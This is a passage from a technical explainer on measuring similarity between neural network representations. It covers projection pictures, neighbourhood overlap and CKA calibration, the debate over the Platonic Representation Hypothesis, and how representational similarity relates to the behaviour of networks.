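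Lause and colleagues have the stronger argument on whether the layouts are arbitrary, since an arbitrary layout would not predict cell types so well. But they agree that the pictures distort distances, and they recommend them only for forming hypotheses. The clusters were much more clearly separated in the t-SNE and UMAP pictures than in the original space. Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that high-dimensional distances are a poor guide, whereas Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can exaggerate separation. Both can be right, because independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE removes that amount. In a neural network, however, the weak directions that look like noise may carry information.

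Two pictures that both show a cluster for each class are weak evidence that the models are alike, because any two accurate image classifiers are likely to separate the classes in their last layers. Differences within classes, or in which classes overlap, are more informative.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, a 2025 literature review, found that researchers commonly interpret distances between clusters in projections that do not preserve those distances.

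### Checking an impression with a number

Neighbourhood overlap checks whether two models really group inputs alike. If m_i is the number of inputs that are among input i's k nearest neighbours in both X and Y, then

$$\mathrm{overlap}_k=\frac{m_1+m_2+\dots+m_N}{kN}$$

We compute the average share of each input's k nearest neighbours that representations X and Y have in common, using the full activations rather than the pictures. Unrelated representations would score about k/(N − 1), which is 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs. Averaging over one class at a time shows which classes the models disagree on. Replacing Y with the picture of X gives the measure that Lause and colleagues used, which tests how well the picture preserves X's neighbours rather than how similar the models are.

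This overlap treats every wrong neighbour alike. Trustworthiness also takes into account how wrong each one is:

$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in U_k(i)}\big(r(i,j)-k\big)$$

U_k(i) contains the inputs that are among i's k nearest in the picture but not in X, and r(i, j) is j's rank among i's neighbours in X. With k = 10, a false neighbour that ranks 12th in X adds 2 to the sum, and one that ranks 900th adds 890. A picture can therefore have low neighbourhood overlap but high trustworthiness if its false neighbours rank just outside the k nearest in X. A related tool, scDEED (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024), flags dubious parts of t-SNE and UMAP pictures and helps to choose their settings.

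A natural check on a PCA plot is the share of variance that the two plotted components explain, (λ₁ + λ₂)/Σλ_i. In the earlier example with 101 directions, the strongest component looks the same in both representations, but the two plotted components explain 50.5% of the variance in X and 99.99% in Y. This difference shows that Y's weak directions have shrunk.

If the picture of one model's activations seems to split dogs into two groups, we can compute the silhouette score of that split in the full activations of both models. It is best to use new photographs, with a rule for assigning them to the groups, because we noticed the split in the original ones.

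### Maps in which each point is a model

A picture of activations can suggest what differs between two models and for which inputs, but it does not measure how similar the models are. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) note in *The topology and geometry of neural representations* that t-SNE and UMAP aim to visualise a single representation. The paper compares representations using tables of distances or graphs of neighbours.

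Projection can also display the results of such comparisons. We measure the distance between every pair of models, for example with Procrustes, and use MDS to place each model as a point. Adeli's *Computation as transformation of representational geometries* provides code that does this for the layers of networks trained on handwritten digits. The code computes a table of distances between images for each layer, measures the angle between each pair of tables and uses MDS to place the layers in a plane. Lines join successive layers into a path. The raw images and the correct labels also appear as points, so a reader can see whether a network's path leads from the images towards the labels.

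These maps also distort distances. The collections in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* needed about 20 dimensions, so a two-dimensional map of them would be less accurate. If four training runs are all equally far apart and MDS places them at the corners of a square, runs at opposite corners look 41% farther apart than runs at neighboring corners, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the runs form pairs. A map also misses any difference that its distance measure ignores. With Procrustes distance, the one-hot code and its rotated version would appear as a single point, even though they differ in sparsity.

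## Are large models converging, and why do the measures disagree?

Similarity scores are the main evidence in a debate about whether large AI models are coming to represent the world in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The shadows correspond to the images and text that the networks learn from.

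Their theoretical argument concerns an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one image and one sentence. They consider contrastive models, which learn to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. The inner products of such a model end up as

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. These probabilities are the same for the images as for the matching sentences, so the two models agree on every distance between inputs.

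The experiments tested a weaker claim. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, so that row i of X held a vision model's activations for an image and row i of Y held a language model's activations for its caption. They computed neighbourhood overlap with ten neighbours for every pair of layers and kept the highest value. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that the models that did well on more tasks had neighbours more similar to each other's.

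"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that an initial test with CKA found only "a very weak trend", even between models of the same kind. The paper suggests that this is because CKA also counts how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter. When CKA was restricted to pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models, the trend became clearer as the number of neighbours fell. The hypothesis therefore rested mainly on a local measure, which depends only on each input's nearest neighbours. CKA, RSA and Procrustes are global measures, which depend on the relations among all inputs.

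### Why scores can rise without more shared structure

Suppose we shuffle the rows of Y so that the captions no longer belong to their images. The two representations now have nothing in common beyond chance, but the average linear CKA over all shufflings is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{eff}}(X)\,D_{\mathrm{eff}}(Y)}}{N-1}$$

with D_eff the effective number of dimensions from the section on single scores. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that statisticians already knew this result for the RV coefficient. The average is positive because the diagonal of each table of inner products holds squared lengths, which are never negative. With 1,024 inputs, two layers with 50 effective dimensions each score about 0.05 by chance, and two layers with 300 score about 0.29. Larger models tend to have wider layers, which can have more effective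 dimensions, so their CKA scores can rise with size even if they share nothing more. The chance level of neighbourhood overlap does not depend on width.

Keeping only the highest score among many layer pairs adds a second bias, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 40-layer models have 1,600. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the expected excess grows at most as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. This growth is slow, but the excess adds to the effect of width.

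Noise in the inputs lowers scores, and it lowers them more for some models than for others. A caption mentions only part of a scene, and another person would have mentioned other parts. A language model that is less sensitive to the wording gets a higher raw score, even if it represents the scene itself no more like the vision model does. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, separates the two effects by using several captions per scene:

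$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{observed}}=\mathrm{CKA}^{*}\cdot A_X\cdot A_Y,\qquad A=\frac{\lVert B\rVert_F}{\lVert B+W/r\rVert_F}$$

CKA* compares the average representations of the scenes. A score computed from only a few captions or views per scene can be lower, because representations also vary within a scene. For example, if the covariance of the captions within a scene equals the covariance of the scene averages, and the images have no noise, a CKA* of 0.6 is measured as 0.3 with one caption per scene and 0.5 with the average of five.

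Kutlu compared a vision model with 16 language models on 3,200 photographs and 5,000 video clips. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters scored higher than every language model with 7 billion. After correction for noise, it scored lower than the Pythia family of language models on the video clips. Noise can also hide or create a trend. Within the Pythia family, raw CKA fell as the models grew, largely because the larger models represented different captions of the same scene less consistently.

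The inputs can also make two networks look alike. Bangachev and colleagues note that a representation depends on both the trained model and the data passed through it. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues added so much random noise to an image classifier's weights that the resulting networks were effectively random. Two of these networks had a first-layer CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original classifier and a version trained further on CIFAR-10. The comparisons used only 20 images, so chance agreement may also have raised both scores.

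### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works with any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly paired. If the study reports the best of many layer pairs, compute them all and keep the maximum.
2. Shuffle the inputs of the second model, using the same new order for all its layers, and repeat the whole calculation, including the maximum.
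3. Do this, say, 200 times and sort the shuffled scores together with the real one. For a 5% significance level, the 191st of the 201 values is the threshold τ.
4. Set scores at or below τ to zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect score remains 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.09, so the order reverses.

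When a comparison reports the highest similarity across all pairs of layers, the shuffled baseline has to take that maximum too. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers each, and the highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum left some inflation, but calibrating the maximum itself removed it.

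Shuffling is valid only if the inputs would be interchangeable when the representations are unrelated. If the inputs come in groups, such as frames from the same video, the shuffling has to preserve the groups. Calibration also doesn't remove similarity inherited from the inputs. When two random networks process the same photographs, each photograph's pixels affect both representations. Shuffling destroys that match along with any other, so the unshuffled score will be well above the threshold.

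### Debiased CKA and the removal of input similarity

For CKA alone, a formula can replace the shuffling. Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The formula leaves out the diagonals of both tables, and with them the squared lengths that cause the bias. If k_i and l_i are the sums of row i in K and L without the diagonal entry, an unbiased estimate of the agreement between the tables is

$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{N(N-3)}\Big(\sum_{i\ne j}K_{ij}L_{ij}-\frac{2}{N-2}\sum_i k_i l_i+\frac{\sum_i k_i\,\sum_i l_i}{(N-1)(N-2)}\Big)$$

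The last two terms do the work of centring. Debiased CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{deb}}=\frac{H(K,L)}{\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}}$$

The measure's average over shufflings is exactly zero at any width, so individual scores can be slightly negative. The variance given by Shi and colleagues implies a standard deviation of about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs, so searching many layers can inflate the score only slightly.

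Cui and colleagues use a regression to remove similarity already present in the inputs. Let K₀ be the table of inner products between the inputs themselves, for instance between the pixels of two photographs. They fit K as a multiple of K₀ and keep what remains:

$$K'=K-\alpha K_0,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\langle K_0,K\rangle}{\langle K_0,K_0\rangle}$$

They do the same for L, then compute CKA from the two remainders. CKA needs tables without negative eigenvalues, so they first set any negative ones to zero and rescale. RSA doesn't need this step.

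The correction lowered the CKA of the two random networks from 0.99 to 0.43 and that of the original and further trained classifiers from 0.95 to 0.72, so the classifiers now scored as more similar than the random networks, as one would expect. In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Averaged over blocks of layers, CKA was clearly higher for 24% of these pairs than for pairs of random networks, and corrected CKA was clearly higher for 50%. For RSA, the correction raised the share from 2% to 25%.

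The regression can remove real agreement between two networks, as when a task rewards both for preserving the geometry of their inputs. The method also assumes that input similarity has a linear, additive effect on K, an assumption that Cui and colleagues checked and found generally adequate.

### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models with the same 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the best layer score correlated with the language model's capability.

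| Measure | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbourhood overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKA among near neighbours only | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

After calibration, the global trends weakened considerably but the local ones did not. A version of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs showed no alignment, so the models seem to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement, because models that agreed on all distances would also have the same neighbours, but the reverse need not hold. They found the same contrast when comparing video models with language models.

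These results weaken the case for global convergence but don't disprove it. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and the calibration itself may have removed part of the trend. CKA's chance level varies between layers, and Shi and colleagues found that the threshold for the best layer pair follows the highest chance level among all pairs, which may not be that of the best-matching pair. If a family's larger models contain layers with many effective dimensions, calibration subtracts more from their scores regardless of which layers actually match. The threshold still gives a valid test of whether two models share anything, but it makes calibrated scores a doubtful basis for comparing models of different sizes.

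Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between CKA and model size within four families of language models, using the best layer pair.

| Family | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared layers fixed in advance, in the middle or at the end of each network, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. Even with the best layer pair, the trends for debiased CKA and neighbourhood overlap changed by at most 0.06. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

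### Which relations converge?

CKA is a global measure that depends on the sizes of distances, while neighbourhood overlap is a local measure that uses only the identities of the neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to separate these two differences. They built a global measure that ignores the sizes of distances from each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of N − 1 links that joins all N inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

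Across the same 204 pairs of models, this overlap also rose with model size after calibration, and its rank correlation with neighbourhood overlap was 0.968. You and colleagues then required the lengths of the shared links to agree. After putting the two models' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared link the weight

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{t}\right)$$

where a smaller t is stricter. The table shows how much of the calibrated score remained on average.

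| t | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Much of this decline is built in, since at t = 0.01 even a 1% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.37. The trend with model size also flattened as t fell, for neighbours and trees alike, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on distances. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models.

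The claim about distances has better support than the claim about global structure. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree is partly a local measure. When Shi and colleagues examined 136 pairs of vision and language models, about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but the evidence did not establish that this number grows with model size.

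### Coarse and fine agreement

How local a neighbourhood is also depends on the number of inputs. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are about 1% of the set and may be fairly different from one another. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours in larger collections. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million, but it stayed stable when they let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection. Pairs of models of the same kind still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections, so the harder test alone does not explain the fall. A vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with others that name the same make.

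Shi and colleagues agree that a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances as the collection grows, and they attribute the fall at least partly to this change of scale. The two accounts are compatible. Vision and language models are similar in how they separate broad categories, but much less similar in how they order items within them. This narrows the Aristotelian hypothesis too, since the neighbourhoods Gröger and colleagues tested were coarse.

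Global measures also differ in how sensitive they are to fine structure. Using detailed captions for ImageNet photographs, Koepke and colleagues found that CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% of that between two vision models, while RSA was only 51–58%. Three principal directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA was 0.75 with only those three directions and 0.55 with all of them. The weaker directions were similar across models of the same kind, so they were not just noise.

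Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend continued in newer language models. It did not continue on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, where a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to ordinary language modelling.

### Noise and the amount of training data

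The original argument also implies that more data and better performance should bring representations together. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, tested this with small networks, training pairs of identical design on separate noisy samples. For two-layer linear networks they derived the correlation between the input directions that the two hidden layers use:

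$$\rho=\begin{cases}\dfrac{S}{S+\frac{1}{a-1}}&a>1\\[2ex]\dfrac{aS}{S+\frac{1}{1-a}}&a<1\end{cases}$$

When the ratio of signal to noise in the training data is 5, the correlation is 0.36 with half as many training examples as input dimensions, zero with equal numbers, and 0.83 with twice as many examples. With equal numbers, the network has just enough freedom to fit every example, including the noise, so each network fits the noise in its own training data.

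Umar and Laio used the ranks of neighbours to measure alignment between image classifiers trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10. Alignment was lower when more of the training labels were wrong, and it dipped near the point where the networks could just fit their training data. Cleaner data and, beyond that point, more data made the networks more alike, as the Platonic hypothesis would predict. But networks with the same error could differ in alignment, and some groups with lower error were less aligned than groups with higher error. The study therefore weakens the idea that better performance by itself produces convergence. It doesn't test the claim about vision and language, because each pair of networks learned from one kind of data.

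### Replies to the criticism

Huh and colleagues anticipated some of these objections, writing that their theoretical argument strictly holds only if images and captions carry the same information, and that otherwise agreement has a ceiling. In their own test, longer captions raised the overlap. Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap levels off at captions of 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models. Shi and colleagues, who argued that calibration may have hidden a global trend, were not part of the original team.

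### Several measures with the same bias

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because global and local measures test different claims. Two models can give every input the same neighbours and still differ in most of the distances between inputs, so a high neighbourhood overlap and a low CKA can both be correct. The strong form of the hypothesis, that models converge on all distances, has little direct support. There is much better evidence that they share a coarse grouping of inputs.

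Using more measures would not have exposed the bias in the raw scores. In the analysis by Gröger and colleagues, linear CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes all rose with model size before calibration and lost most or all of that trend afterwards. Someone who computed all three without calibrating them would have seen them agree and might have taken this as independent confirmation, even though width and the search over layers had inflated all three.

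Local measures can also share errors with global ones. Huh and colleagues had cut off the largest activations before scaling each row to length one. With this preprocessing, Shi and colleagues found that both CKA and neighbourhood overlap rose with model size in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.84 after they subtracted the average shuffled score. When they scaled the rows without cutting off the largest activations, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. The global measure (CKA) and the local one (neighbourhood overlap) agreed both times, so comparing them did not reveal that the result depended on the preprocessing.

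## Does similar representation mean similar behaviour?

Two networks can have identical hidden layers but different outputs, or the same outputs despite very different hidden layers. Both can happen even in networks with one hidden layer and no ReLU. What a similarity score guarantees about behaviour depends largely on whether we use the model's existing readout or attach a new one to the representation.

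### One function, many hidden layers

Let a linear network turn an input u into the hidden activations W₁u and then into the output W₂W₁u. The rows of X are the vectors W₁u for the N inputs. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹:

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)\,u=W_2W_1u$$

The output stays the same for every possible input, but X becomes XQᵀ, so the table of inner products XXᵀ becomes XQᵀQXᵀ. If Q is a rotation or reflection, QᵀQ is the identity and the table does not change, but other choices of Q generally change it.

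Suppose the network copies its input, so W₁ and W₂ are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and the inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Let Q multiply the second hidden unit by 10. The hidden layer then maps the second and fourth inputs to (0, 10) and (0, −10), and the new W₂ divides that unit by 10. Between the old and new hidden layers, linear CKA is 0.71 and the Procrustes overlap is 0.77, although the two networks behave identically. If we instead keep W₁ the same and multiply W₂ by −1, every output changes sign, but CKA, CCA and the Procrustes overlap between the hidden layers remain exactly 1.

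Mean CCA is also 1 in the first case, because applying an invertible Q does not change it. But a hidden layer can carry parts of the input that the task does not need, as long as W₂ gives them zero weight or cancels their effect. No invertible map can add or remove these extra directions, so CCA changes as well.

### Four classes of solution

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived formulas for all the weights that minimise the squared training error of such a network, provided the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. They sorted these solutions into four overlapping classes by what else the weights minimise.

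| Class | What the weights also minimise | Does the training data fix XXᵀ? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solution | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares solution | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the whole map | No |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Yes |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Yes |

General and least-squares solutions differ only in how they treat input directions that never occur in the training data, so their hidden layers can vary in the same ways on that data. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-agnostic. In their small example task, a network learns each item's place in a hierarchy from random input vectors. In one exact solution, the hidden activations form the shape of an elephant, and the table of their inner products does not reflect the hierarchy.

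In the two minimum-norm classes, the training data determine the representation X up to a rotation or reflection, and X is task-specific. On the hierarchy task, the table for the minimum representation norm shows the hierarchy: items that are closer in it are more similar. The table for the minimum weight norm mixes the hierarchy with the similarities among the inputs. The two tables match if the inputs are whitened.

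The minimum-representation-norm solution gives the tightest link between representation and behaviour. If the rows of F are the network's outputs, the formula for its hidden layer amounts to

$$XX^{\top}=(FF^{\top})^{1/2}$$

Squaring the hidden table therefore recovers the outputs' table. Two such networks with the same hidden table must have the same outputs up to a rotation or reflection, which is why the change of sign above went unnoticed. The task fixes everything about the hidden layer except its rotation, which CKA and Procrustes ignore. Sparsity depends on rotation, so the task doesn't fix it either.

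### Random walks among equal solutions

Braun and colleagues then changed the weights in random walks within a class of solutions, keeping the network's function the same throughout each walk. They compared hidden layers from separate walks, including pairs with the same function and pairs with different functions.

First they used linear regression to predict one hidden layer from another. On average, the regression explained slightly more variance when the networks had the same function, but the class of solution mattered more. When the functions differed, least-squares solutions were the best predictors and minimum-weight-norm solutions the worst. When the functions were the same, the poorest predictions came from using a task-specific layer to predict a task-agnostic one. Task-agnostic layers also carry input directions that the task does not need, so they can predict more and are harder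 to predict. A high regression score may therefore mean only that the predicting network keeps a lot of information about its input.

RSA scores that involved a task-agnostic layer fluctuated unpredictably during the walks, whether or not the networks computed the same function, while scores between task-specific layers stayed constant. But a minimum-representation-norm network and a minimum-weight-norm network did not match perfectly even when they computed the same function, because the two kinds of network have different tables.

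A linear readout trained on the hidden layer at the start of a walk soon failed. The network itself made no new errors, because its W₂ changed along with W₁.

### Why noise in the weights matters

If so many hidden layers will do, something other than the task must explain why trained networks often have task-specific ones. Braun and colleagues examined robustness to noise. Suppose we add independent noise of variance σ² to every input coordinate. The expected loss is then

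$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2+\text{constant}$$

Robustness to input noise depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for every Q. It favours a small overall map, and hence the least-squares solutions, but does not favour one hidden layer over another.

Now add random errors E₁ and E₂ to the weights instead. The output becomes

$$(W_2+E_2)(W_1+E_1)u=W_2W_1u+E_2W_1u+W_2E_1u+E_2E_1u$$

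The errors average to zero and are independent, so the expected squares of the extra terms add up. The second term grows with the size of the hidden activations W₁u, because errors in W₂ multiply them. The third grows with the size of W₂, which multiplies the errors in W₁. The last term does not depend on the weights. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is therefore ‖X‖² + ‖W₂‖² plus a constant, up to a common factor. Minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise this same sum.

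A linear network with one hidden unit that must turn an input of 1 into an output of 1 can have weights a and 1/a, for any nonzero a. Noise in the input has the same effect on the output for every a. Noise in the weights adds a squared error proportional to a² + 1/a², which is 2 at a = 1 and about 100 at a = 10.

Accuracy on new data does not determine the hidden layer's representation either. Braun and colleagues proved that task-agnostic solutions can reach the lowest possible error on a second dataset. Their analysis covers all possible solutions, so it does not show which ones training usually finds. Training from small initial weights tends to favour solutions with small norms, which would make task-specific layers more common in practice than the size of the solution set suggests.

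### Elephants in a ReLU network

Nobody has a complete description of the solutions for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues ran experiments. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The hidden units' activations on 1,024 training images form a square grid of numbers. Braun and colleagues adjusted the weights until this grid looked like a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted class of every training image the same.

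The constraint applied only to the predicted labels, so the network's confidence and its answers on other images could have changed. A stricter test used changes that do not affect the network's output, such as duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or adding units with outgoing weights of zero. These changes were enough to make the table of inner products task-agnostic.

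The results for noise also held in networks trained from eight random starts. Rescaling units, adding useless ones or duplicating existing ones made test error rise faster as noise was added to the weights. Duplication did less harm than the other two because noise partly averages out over copies. None of the three changes made the networks more sensitive to input noise.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, explain why such small tricks go so far. If x_j is the j-th column of X, holding one unit's responses to all the inputs, then

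$$XX^{\top}=\sum_j x_jx_j^{\top}$$

Each unit adds its own table to the total. Duplicating a unit makes its table count twice. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 makes its table count nine times. A new unit with outgoing weights of zero can add any table that a ReLU unit can produce. Theiss and colleagues proved that, for a network with one hidden layer, the known changes that preserve its output all reduce to adding, duplicating and scaling units.

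They then fixed a reference table of inner products, such as one from brain recordings, and asked which RSA scores a ReLU network could reach without changing its function. They computed the RSA score as the correlation between this table and the network's own. Adding hidden units widens the range of possible scores until it reaches limits that are the same for every function. If the number of inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, scores arbitrarily close to 1 and −1 are generally possible with any reference. For images of 784 pixels, this covers comparisons on up to 785 images. However, the proof requires a wide network, with up to 4,949 hidden units beyond the minimum for the function when comparing 100 images.

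Choosing the smallest weights can remove this freedom, as in linear networks. Under certain conditions, including linear independence, the smallest weights give a single table, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Theiss and colleagues found ReLU networks with two hidden units for XOR, a small logic task, and all of them meet these conditions.

A common explanation for why networks converge on similar representations is that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways. Theiss and colleagues point out that the number of possible hidden layers need not shrink if networks grow along with their tasks. In that case, the explanation also requires a preference for some solutions over others, such as those with small weights.

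### What outputs reveal about the last layer

Just before the output, behaviour constrains a representation more tightly. Many classifiers and language models compute the probability of a label or next word y from the inner product between the last layer's activations f(u) and a vector g(y):

$$p(y\mid u)=\frac{\exp\big(f(u)^{\top}g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(u)^{\top}g(y')\big)}$$

A known theorem states that if two such models give identical probabilities for all inputs, an invertible linear map turns one model's last layer into the other's. Mean CCA between them is then 1, while CKA and Procrustes can still differ. The theorem assumes that the activations and the label vectors each vary in every dimension of the layer (the diversity condition). This requires more labels than dimensions, which is usual for language models but not true of a ten-class classifier with a 512-unit last layer.

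Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can produce nearly identical probabilities without having similar last-layer representations. They compared the probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. In their construction, each model places every input near the vector of its correct label, but the two models arrange the labels differently around the space. Lengthening the label vectors from 3 to 18 lowered the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean CCA stayed at about 0.001. With longer vectors, each model assigns almost all the probability to the correct label, so the other labels hardly affect the divergence. But the activations still depend just as much on the ratios among those labels' tiny probabilities.

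Two CIFAR-10 classifiers whose last layer had only two dimensions also performed about equally well despite arranging the classes differently. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one, and between cars and horses in the other. Mean CCA was 0.55, and the test losses were 1.19 and 1.18. However, the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly equal.

Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance between output distributions that gives weight to unlikely labels. If this distance is at most ε and the last layer has M dimensions, a dissimilarity measure related to CCA is at most 2Mε. With 512 dimensions, ε must be below about 0.001 for the bound to be informative. The distances between the CIFAR-10 models were too large for the bound to be informative even with two dimensions.

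### When similarity is sufficient

Much of this seems to conflict with the result in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity.

They start from the idea that information matters only if a readout can use it. One first states a family of permitted readouts, such as all linear ones. The usable information that a representation X has about a task T is the amount by which the best readout in the family reduces the prediction loss:

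$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to T)=H_{\mathcal V}(T)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid X)$$

Here H(T) is the lowest loss without using X, and H(T | X) is the lowest loss using X. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither has usable information about the task that the other lacks. They are representationally similar if some map in the family turns X into Y exactly and another turns Y into X.

To see why the second implies the first, suppose a map s in the family turns X into Y, and h is a good readout for Y. Then applying s followed by h gives an equally good readout for X. The same argument works in the other direction, and for every task whose answer is a function of the input. It requires deterministic layers and a family that is closed under composition, meaning that two permitted maps in a row make another permitted map. Linear maps are closed under composition, but networks with one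 hidden layer are not, because composing two of them gives a network with more than one hidden layer.

Networks can behave similarly but have different representations, because they can discard different information. For example, two cat detectors may be equally accurate even though a layer in one keeps the background colour and a layer in the other keeps the camera angle, so neither layer can be reconstructed from the other.

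When two representations X and Y do not match exactly, Almudévar and Ortega measure the share of Y's variance that the best allowed map from X reproduces. They do the same from Y to X and use the lower of the two values as the score. If the allowed maps are rotations with uniform scaling, the score is the squared Procrustes overlap. Allowing additional maps can raise this score but cannot lower it.

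They tested the result on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. They measured functional similarity by stitching two networks together and dividing the combined network's accuracy by that of the network that supplied the later layers. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that this ratio exceeded 0.95 also approached 1. High ratios were also common when representational similarity was low. Stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other, so testing only one direction is not enough to establish functional similarity.

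In fully connected networks, CKA (R² = 0.94) and RSA (0.91) correlated closely with the score for rotations with scaling, and SVCCA less closely (0.65). These correlations are not proofs, so the guarantee does not apply to a CKA score. The experiments compared only supervised image models with the same type of architecture, and included no transformers.

### Two meanings of function

Braun and colleagues use "function" to mean the map from inputs to outputs that a network computes with its own readout. Almudévar and Ortega use it to mean what the best readout from a stated family could extract. The linear network shows how the two can differ.

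| Change to the network | Its own outputs | What a new linear readout could extract |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ becomes QW₁ and W₂ becomes W₂Q⁻¹ | Same | Same |
| W₂ changes sign and W₁ stays the same | Different | Same |
| The hidden layer gains a unit that tracks the background, with outgoing weights of zero | Same | More |

The sufficiency theorem concerns the last column. In the second row, the hidden layers are identical, so both can support the same tasks, and the theorem holds even though the outputs differ. In the first row, the hidden layers are equivalent if the family contains all linear maps, but not if it contains only rotations. The rotation case is consistent with the theorem because similarity is not a necessary condition in it. The last row shows equal behaviour with unequal representations, which both papers allow.

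A similarity score can therefore support a claim about what two layers make available to later stages, but showing that two models behave alike also requires evidence about their readouts.

### Plugging one model into the other

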